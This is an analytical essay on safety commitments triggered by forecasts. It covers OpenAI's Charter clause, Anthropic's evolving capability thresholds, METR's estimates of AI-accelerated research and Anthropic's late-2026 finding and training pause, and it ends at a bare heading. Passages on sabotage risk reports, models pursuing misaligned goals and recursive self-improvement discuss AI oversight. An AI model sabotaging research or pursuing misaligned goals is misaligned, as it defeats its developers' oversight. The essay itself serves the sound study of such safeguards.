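# Safety commitments triggered by contested forecasts: how to write, judge and enforce them

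## What a forecast-triggered commitment is

A forecast-triggered commitment is a promise to act once the judged probability of a stated event passes a stated level. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make such promises about dangers that have not yet arrived. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, made an early one in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave an example of a typical trigger, a "better-than-even chance" that the other project would succeed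 within two years.

The trigger is the condition that brings the promised action into force, here a probability above one half that the rival will succeed within two years. The consequence is that action, here OpenAI giving up its own attempt and helping the rival. OpenAI is the bound party, the one that must act. It named no forecaster and no decider, meaning the person or body whose finding that the trigger has been met counts. By default OpenAI does both jobs, so it would have to declare that it was losing the race. It would also have to find that the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter contains no test for either. Because of the words "before we do", OpenAI would also need to forecast its own progress. The Charter doesn't settle whether the commitment applies if a rival has a 55 percent chance of success within two years and OpenAI has a 60 percent chance.

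OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, including the clause, but the company probably no longer plans to honour it. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles in *Our principles* (2026), and stepping aside for a rival is not among them. The closest he came was to say he expected periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave no probability or date for this and didn't say who would decide. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, interpreted the omission as meaning that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman neither repeated the clause nor withdrew it. In June, however, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November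 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that from a commercial perspective competition "drives progress".

### Events and forecasts

An event trigger fires when something has happened, such as a model failing a safety test. A forecast trigger fires when somebody judges that it probably will happen, for example that a model will probably fail that test within a year. OpenAI included both in one sentence of its first Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it issued in December 2023. It promised to harden its security if "we reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a high level of risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop commitments of this kind, quotes the sentence in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A test result can settle whether a model has reached that level, but a forecast requires a judgment about models that do not exist yet, and careful people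 may disagree about it.

Drafters accept that difficulty because safeguards take time to build. Suppose that protecting a model against theft by a capable attacker takes eighteen months. A company that starts when a test reveals the dangerous ability must either stop for eighteen months or run an exposed model for that long. The eighteen months are the lead time, the time needed to carry out the consequence. A forecast trigger avoids this choice if the forecast extends at least as far ahead as the lead time. OpenAI may have chosen two years for that reason, though it did not explain the figure.

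Some drafters still use an event as the trigger but choose one that should happen earlier. The AI company Anthropic did this in its 2023 policy, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes. Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. It aimed to set the trigger at a level of ability that models would reach with about one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the level it feared. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still need about 1.5 times more effective compute to reach the feared level. This event trigger depends on a forecast, because the margin holds only if ability grows with compute roughly as Anthropic assumed.

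METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a post by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends conditional promises partly because people who disagree about the danger can sign the same one. Those who fear AI expect the tests to stop development in time, and those who think it too early to worry expect the tests to let it continue. A promise triggered by a forecast instead of an event loses some of this advantage. Both groups can agree to wait for a test result, but they will argue about the danger again as soon as somebody has to judge whether its probability has passed the threshold.

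METR warned that evaluators might not be able to use tests to catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms, where the trigger fires needlessly. (The opposite error, a trigger that fails to fire when it should, is a miss.) People also dispute whether an event has happened. The short post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause development if AI looked deceptive, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some degree of agency, and argues that all of these have happened or nearly happened. It answers doubters by saying that a pause is due when a system looks "potentially dangerous, not definitely dangerous", which turns the event trigger into a forecast trigger with a low threshold.

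Even a carefully written event can contain a probability. The main example in the Carnegie Endowment primer is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A note suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Evaluators can't observe that probability directly, so they infer it from safer and easier tasks. Event triggers and forecast triggers therefore differ in degree.

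### When a probability is wrong

Suppose a panel puts the chance that a rival will build AGI within two years at 60 percent, and after two years nobody has built it. The panel may still have been right, because it gave this outcome a 40 percent chance, and a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. A sceptic who had put the chance of AGI at 20 percent gave the same outcome an 80 percent chance. The outcome was twice as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under the panel's, so a reader who had trusted both equally would now be only two-thirds confident in the sceptic.

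A long record is better evidence. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they give. If only four out of ten such events happen, bad luck is a plausible explanation, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about one time in six. If only 40 out of 100 happen, the shortfall is about four standard deviations, and bad luck is no longer plausible, provided the events are independent of one another. A well-calibrated forecaster may still not be useful, because someone who gives every year the same average chance of disaster may be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a dangerous year from a safe one.

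This method is hard to apply to commitments. With a threshold of one half, whether a commitment is triggered can depend on the difference between, say, 49 and 51 percent. A forecaster would need a record of about 2,500 independent forecasts for a gap that small to equal two standard errors, and no forecaster of AGI has one.

Acting on a forecast can also change whether the predicted event happens. If a company pauses and the pause works, the feared event never happens, and critics can call the forecast a false alarm. Under the Charter, OpenAI's help would make the rival's success more likely, which would make the forecast look more accurate. A drafter can ask for the probability on a stated assumption, usually that the bound party does nothing, but nobody can check the answer once that party has acted. Evidence about a forecaster's calibration therefore has to come mostly from questions on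 which nobody acted.

### Promises that become costly to keep

A bound party that trusts the forecast may still not want to act on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analysed the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A promise that was wise to make may no longer be worth keeping when it falls due. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. People would stay away if they believed that the government would never put up dams and levees. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the best course, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

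Their two-period model isolates the cause. A government sets a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂, while the public makes decisions x₁ and later x₂. Social welfare S depends on all four. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ that they expect. When the second period comes, x₁ lies in the past, and the government picks the π₂ at which

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the outset would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁. It would add this term to the left-hand side:

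(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The two choices agree only if the extra term is zero, which happens when expectations do not change what people do in the first period or when that change does not affect welfare. In the flood plain example, x₁ is the decision to build a house and π₂ is the decision to build the levee.

Nobody in the model is greedy or short-sighted. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on the two economists' award stresses that the result holds even when policymakers want the same things as citizens. A company also has a private interest. When it makes a safety promise, researchers may join it, regulators may hold back and rivals may make similar promises. By the time the trigger is met, the company has had most of those benefits but still has to keep the promise. OpenAI has much more to lose by doing so than it did in its non-profit days. In April 2026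 Desmarais reported a valuation of $800 billion for its competitor Anthropic, on a par with OpenAI's own. A forecast trigger also offers an easier way out than an event trigger, because a company that would rather not act can put the probability at 45 percent without breaking its word.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules instead of choosing afresh each time. But rules that are hard to change leave little room to respond to shocks, as the Nobel Prize account also notes. Later research on monetary policy therefore turned towards institutions, above all independent central banks with a price-stability objective set in advance. The problem returns, however, in forward guidance, in which a central bank publicly states the conditions under which it will change interest rates.

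A party may break a promise not from time inconsistency but because the drafters failed to foresee something that makes keeping it harmful by their own standards. A fair test is whether they would still have wanted to be bound if they had known what was coming. Drafters can cover some of these cases with an escape clause, which lets the bound party depart from its promise in stated circumstances. METR proposed one for a developer that finds the risk from its rivals' progress unacceptably high and has tried every other way to reduce it. The developer could keep building more capable systems, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

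### Facts that no court can check

A rule can work even when the future is uncertain. Kydland and Prescott noted that a policy can be a function "contingent upon observables", so that the action it requires depends on what happens. But in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies what agreements can achieve, a fact is observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable only if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a court. A buyer and a supplier may both know that a batch of parts is shoddy, while a judge has only the paperwork and two conflicting accounts. A contract that makes payment depend on "good quality" then binds them only weakly, because the party in the wrong can deny what both of them know.

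Probabilities are hard to use as triggers because a court can verify that a named panel published a figure of 60 percent on a certain day, but not that the figure was right. Drafters can tie the promise to the published number, which is easy to prove, but somebody must produce that number and might skew it. Or they can tie the promise to the danger itself, which is what everyone cares about but neither side can prove. Terms such as "value-aligned" raise the same difficulty, even without a number.

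Often only one side can observe the facts. For example, only the developer sees the test results of its unreleased models. Under the Charter, OpenAI would be the outsider and would depend on a rival for evidence of that rival's progress. A rival that wanted OpenAI to stop competing would have reason to overstate that progress. Most AI commitments are voluntary, so employees, journalists and regulators usually judge whether they have been kept, rather than courts. Like courts, they can act only on what someone can show them.

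### History: if-then commitments in AI, 2023–2024

The Charter's clause had no immediate successors. Current commitments of this kind date from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, consulted several parties about what it named responsible scaling policies. In a September 2023 post, METR asked each developer to state which dangerous abilities its current protections could not handle, how it would test for them, and whether it was prepared to pause if protections fell behind. METR credited much of the thinking to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and thanked Karnofsky and its own Chris Painter for help with framing.

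Anthropic published the first such policy the same month and credited ARC Evals in the announcement with originating the framework. The policy committed the company to pausing whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards, a commitment Anthropic has since loosened. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. All three policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. DeepMind at first did not specify which safeguards went with which threshold. Sixteen companies also announced they would have similar frameworks in place by a 2025 summit in France.

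Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024 gave these policies a common form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary to ensure this. He took the name "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper. He expected voluntary promises to fail in the long run when large commercial opportunities were at stake, and hoped that regulators would adopt whatever proved practical.

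In his second paper that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities to serve as thresholds, which he called tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. To qualify, a capability had to carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, and it had to be one that might emerge relatively soon. Both criteria depend on forecasts, and Karnofsky expected "judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance" to play a large part in which commitments anyone made.

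## How AI companies' capability thresholds came to rest on forecasts

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Under the first version, a test result would trigger stronger safeguards. Under the ninth, the company can find that it has met a threshold based on progress it expects but has not yet seen. It disclosed such a finding on 10 November 2026. Anthropic moved towards forecasts in stages, partly because its tests no longer produced clear results.

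### Levels, tests and a buffer

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards were stricter than ASL-2 safeguards and would be required if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped to fill them in later.

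Anthropic's tests would give warning in time only if they left the planned safety buffer, a sixfold gap in effective compute. To check this, evaluators had to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform before anyone had trained it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. In one domain it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities kept improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

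That same month, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. Evaluators would now estimate informally how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. Version 2.0 also ended the commitment to tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers or prove too cautious. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. How far is sufficient depends on how fast models are improving and how soon the next evaluation comes, so every such argument contains a forecast, though no longer a numerical one. The forecast also had to cover a longer period, because the new version allowed six months of improvements after a model's main training before a full assessment, up from three.

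Version 2.0 contained Anthropic's first threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D), and version 2.1, from March 2025, split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. The threshold that Anthropic declared met in 2026 derives from the higher one.

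### The zone of ambiguity

The limits of testing became clearest in biology. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge is probably not dangerous, but passing does not show that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity". An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

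Anthropic responded by acting as if its models had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described its approach in such cases as precautionary. It could take this approach because the safeguards turned out to be feasible at a reasonable cost, so a false alarm would not have hurt the company much. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could take the evidence to governments and other companies and ask them to act too. But the precaution did little to persuade anyone else, because a finding that Anthropic could not rule out the danger made only a weak case.

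The threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, presented a similar problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely solely on its own finding about the threshold.

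In its February Risk Report, a new kind of document on the dangers of its models, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and objected to its survey about the use of the model inside the company, because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially long before automating it fully, which would matter later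 in the year.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Two weeks after its finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It gave three reasons: the zone of ambiguity had muddled the public case for risk, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels would be very hard for a single company to meet. On the last point it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible".

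Anthropic's new policy separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It could have kept to the old policy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that anyone could comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

The rewrite also changed the trigger. Anthropic now states that it cannot say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It has to weigh all its evidence together, as it already did in biology. Of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite, only the zone of ambiguity explains this change, because the politics and the burden of the higher levels would have been just as troublesome if the tests had given clear answers.

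### The AI research threshold, term by term

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains the threshold that Anthropic declared met four months later. The threshold covers AI systems that can do all the work of a large, elite research team or dramatically speed it up. It is met if Anthropic has models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, that the automation of research is plausibly responsible, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

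Doubling the rate means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline. In the policy's own example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times.

Two such years multiply it by

9 × 9 = 81 times,

and a company has doubled its rate of progress if it achieves the 81-fold increase in a single year. An 18-fold increase would be twice the usual multiple but only about 1.3 years' worth of progress, because growth of this kind compounds.

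If AI helps researchers find better algorithms but compute still grows threefold, the example requires algorithms to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, put the required speed-up in algorithms at two to three times. To estimate what this would take from researchers, she assumed a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends about equally on labour L and on compute for experiments K, with a rate proportional to √(L × K). If K is unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. She then raised her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Researchers could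 therefore become several times more productive without the company meeting the threshold. Since version 3.1, of April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic means a doubling of progress, not of productivity.

Anthropic has to compare its rate of progress with two baselines. The historical baseline is the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and the other is the pace it would expect without such help. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old pace because good ideas had become scarce, but AI restores it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before, so the historical baseline keeps the trigger from firing. If a company instead buys enough computing power to expect double its old pace without AI, it has to reach four times the old pace, twice what it would expect without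 AI. The historical baseline comes from records, though someone must still decide when AI's contribution became significant. Nobody can observe the other baseline, because it describes a hypothetical year without AI's help.

The attribution condition is easier to meet. It need only be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. "Plausible" is a low standard, and "substantially" could describe half of the effect or less.

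The remaining condition concerns the future. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems and each round speeds up the next. A single lasting increase to a faster but steady pace of progress would not qualify. In July Anthropic rewrote the threshold to reflect this, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

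The words "or expect" meant that a forecast of the doubling could be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic didn't specify how likely the doubling had to be, or how soon it had to happen. OpenAI's Charter had suggested both: a better-than-even chance within two years.

### August to early November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new wording, came out in August and listed the updated threshold among the changes to the policy. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its Claude models produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that Anthropic based this assessment on leading indicators, measures that should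 move before benchmark scores do. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

Anthropic had been less definite in the private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, but a reader who knows that the threshold is two will take "less than two" to mean that the company is still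 some distance below it.

The next disclosures came in documents for investors. On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. Zinner compared this filing with its two amendments. In October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

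The admission is a good argument for a trigger based on expectations. If Anthropic tends to notice an acceleration only afterwards, a trigger based on observation will fire late. But the admission is also a reason to be wary of the company's forecasts, because a developer that missed an acceleration while it was happening may not be good at predicting the next one.

### METR's estimates

On 5 November METR published two documents, a review of the August report and a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In its summary of the study, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks with internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and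 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The main published figure is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the same range and the 1.4 figure. METR suggested that the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

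Small differences between these ratios correspond to large differences in growth. The table applies the ratios to the policy's example of a baseline year with ninefold growth, on the assumption that a year's progress on the index corresponds to a year's growth in effective compute.

| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier rate | Growth in effective compute in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Other choices of analysis, lowest | 1.1 | 11-fold |
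| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Bottom of METR's 95 percent interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Top of METR's 95 percent interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |
| Other choices of analysis, highest | 2.9 | 585-fold |

METR's interval includes 2, so the benchmark scores alone do not establish whether progress had doubled. Treating the interval as a probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40 percent chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. A doubling was therefore plausible but less likely than not, and whether Anthropic counts as having doubled its pace depends on which standard of proof is applied. METR summarized its own view more loosely than the interval. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast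 as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that a single model, Mythos, brought a sudden jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A single jump calls for a different finding than sustained acceleration does, because it gives no reason to expect further acceleration. The data that best distinguish the two come from internal models, which outsiders cannot test.

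METR's ratio also differs slightly from the one in the policy. METR compared the past year with the average pace over nineteen months, whereas the policy uses the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. If Anthropic improved faster than average during part of those nineteen months, for at least three model generations and for reasons other than AI, the correct baseline is higher and the ratio is lower. This is a real possibility because Anthropic believes that factors other than AI caused the speed-up of 2025.

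Lorica reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though they called this judgment substantially uncertain. An 80 percent share would easily meet the attribution condition, but it complicates the comparison with a year without AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then without AI the rate would still have been about 1.18 times the old one. Progress is then only 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, well short of double. On this strict reading, METR's ratio would have to reach about 2.7 before Anthropic met the threshold. But the strict reading also makes the attribution condition pointless, since AI would account for the whole difference by definition. Anthropic may have meant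 something looser, such as the pace it would have projected from earlier trends. Its wording allows both readings, and METR's central figures give different answers under each.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, the date that the August report covered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning threshold. Zinner reports that, according to METR, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. These researchers had access to the private evidence and were still unsure.

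The day after METR published, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed. She had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version, and relied on the public report and the text of the policy. Her view does not directly contradict the researchers' because they were assessing the situation in July, while she used data up to October, after three more months of fast progress.

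Her summary of the policy includes a doubled rate and a plausible link to automation, but omits the condition that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The omission weakens her argument less than it might because, as Lorica notes, METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. She also didn't need the measured ratio to reach 2, since Anthropic only has to expect a doubling. Her conclusion is reasonable if a ratio of about 1.9 and rising is enough to create that expectation. Someone who thinks the condition requires the data to already show double the fastest earlier pace could disagree based on the same figures.

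Forecasts made before the study are little help in choosing between these views. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These forecasts were too low if METR's main estimate is right, but roughly correct if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's wider range.

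### The finding of 10 November

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) dated 9 November. Zinner reports that the company did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff. The next day, in a second amendment to its share-offering papers, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

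The two documents are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the acceleration route concerns the pace of the company's work across models, including ones it has yet to build. The words "or expect" in the policy allowed Anthropic to make its finding before any released model had met the threshold, when it could otherwise have reported only that it was getting close.

Anthropic also said in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score obtained in October reflects research done months earlier, and a trend takes several models to establish. By the time a doubling shows up in the scores, the company has been working at the faster pace for some time. Relying on expected rather than observed progress removes this delay, and the sixfold buffer was supposed to provide the same benefit in 2023. Anthropic tried to quantify the gap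 between the test and the danger in 2023, but it gave no such number with its 2026 finding.

The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts of this sort but could not publish them. Without a date or a figure, nobody outside the company can score the forecast later. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic could answer that it had meant a later model, and if progress speeds up, outsiders still won't know whether the forecast was accurate or right only about the direction. The public has almost no evidence about the forecast on which the finding rests, although it has a good deal about whether Anthropic's pace had doubled by October.

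Anthropic announced no immediate change alongside the finding. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### The pause of 30 November

Twenty days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development, and was delaying the start of work on its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about the delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a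 model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The training delay bears more directly than the release pause on a threshold about the speed of research, because it postpones the creation of a more capable model instead of only keeping finished models from the public. Researchers can still use the models they already have, however.

Amodei said Anthropic was delaying because it had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for training the next generation of models than it had at the time. It would use the delay mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

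In that passage Amodei did not mention the threshold or the finding of 10 November. Eadicicco attributed the release pause to safety and security in general, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the training delay to safety concerns. Neither report linked these decisions to the threshold. A connection is still plausible, because the finding concerned future models, the delay applied to the next one, and both came in the same month. Other explanations are also possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally. She also reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors did not regard the pause as a serious loss, at least that day.

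Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay anything when it meets the AI research threshold, except under certain promises that depend on what competitors are doing. Since April, Anthropic has also stated explicitly that it may pause development or release when the policy does not require a pause. It could have ordered the same pause in November even if it had found that the threshold was not met.

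## Choosing what the trigger measures

A drafter can base a trigger on an observed event, a forecast or a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in place of the danger. Anthropic's AI research threshold combines an event with a forecast, since it is met if the company either observes or expects a doubled rate of progress.

| | Observed event | Proxy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | None, unless the event comes before the danger | Depends on how far the limit is from the danger, which the drafter must estimate | As long as the period that the forecast covers |
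| Closeness to the danger | Close if the event is the harm itself, looser if it is an early sign | Rests on a past correlation that may break | The question can name the danger itself |
| Ease of checking | Easy if an outsider runs the test | Easy for anyone with access to the model | Anyone can check the published figure, but not whether it was right |
| Ease of gaming | The bound party can delay or avoid the test | The bound party can move the number without changing the danger | The forecaster can shade the figure and still look honest |

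A proxy still requires a forecast. Its drafter makes one when choosing the number at which the danger probably begins, and the bound party must keep to that estimate. With a forecast trigger, someone makes a new estimate at every review, who can consider new evidence but may also be under new pressure.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to pay for the response to disease outbreaks in poor countries. Together with related swaps, they provided up to $425 million of cover. Investors received high interest, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. The bonds would pay out in full for a coronavirus only if twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began, it had killed at least 2,500 people, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases were still growing. A private modelling firm, AIR Worldwide,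 checked these conditions against reports from the World Health Organization (WHO).

China reported the first cases of what became COVID-19 to the WHO on 31 December 2019. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The virus had killed more than 2,500 people by the end of February, but the twelve weeks ran until late March. On 17 April, when the WHO had counted more than two million cases, AIR Worldwide announced that the outbreak had met every condition as of 31 March. This released $195.84 million, the most that the bonds and swaps could pay for a coronavirus. The money was to be shared among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

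Nobody could seriously dispute the trigger or manipulate it, but it measured deaths and elapsed time, so the money arrived after the harm. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, because it never killed 20 people in a second country. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this mismatch between what the trigger measures and the actual loss.

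The World Bank could have gained time by using the WHO's declaration of an emergency as the trigger. The declaration is a public event with a date, but the WHO bases it on expert advice about what is likely to happen next. The COVID-19 declaration came 78 days before AIR Worldwide's announcement. The WHO declared two new emergencies during the bonds' three-year life, for the Congolese Ebola outbreak and COVID-19, so this trigger would have caught both without a false alarm. But governments and investors would have lobbied the WHO as soon as hundreds of millions of dollars depended on its decision.

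### What pretraining loss measures

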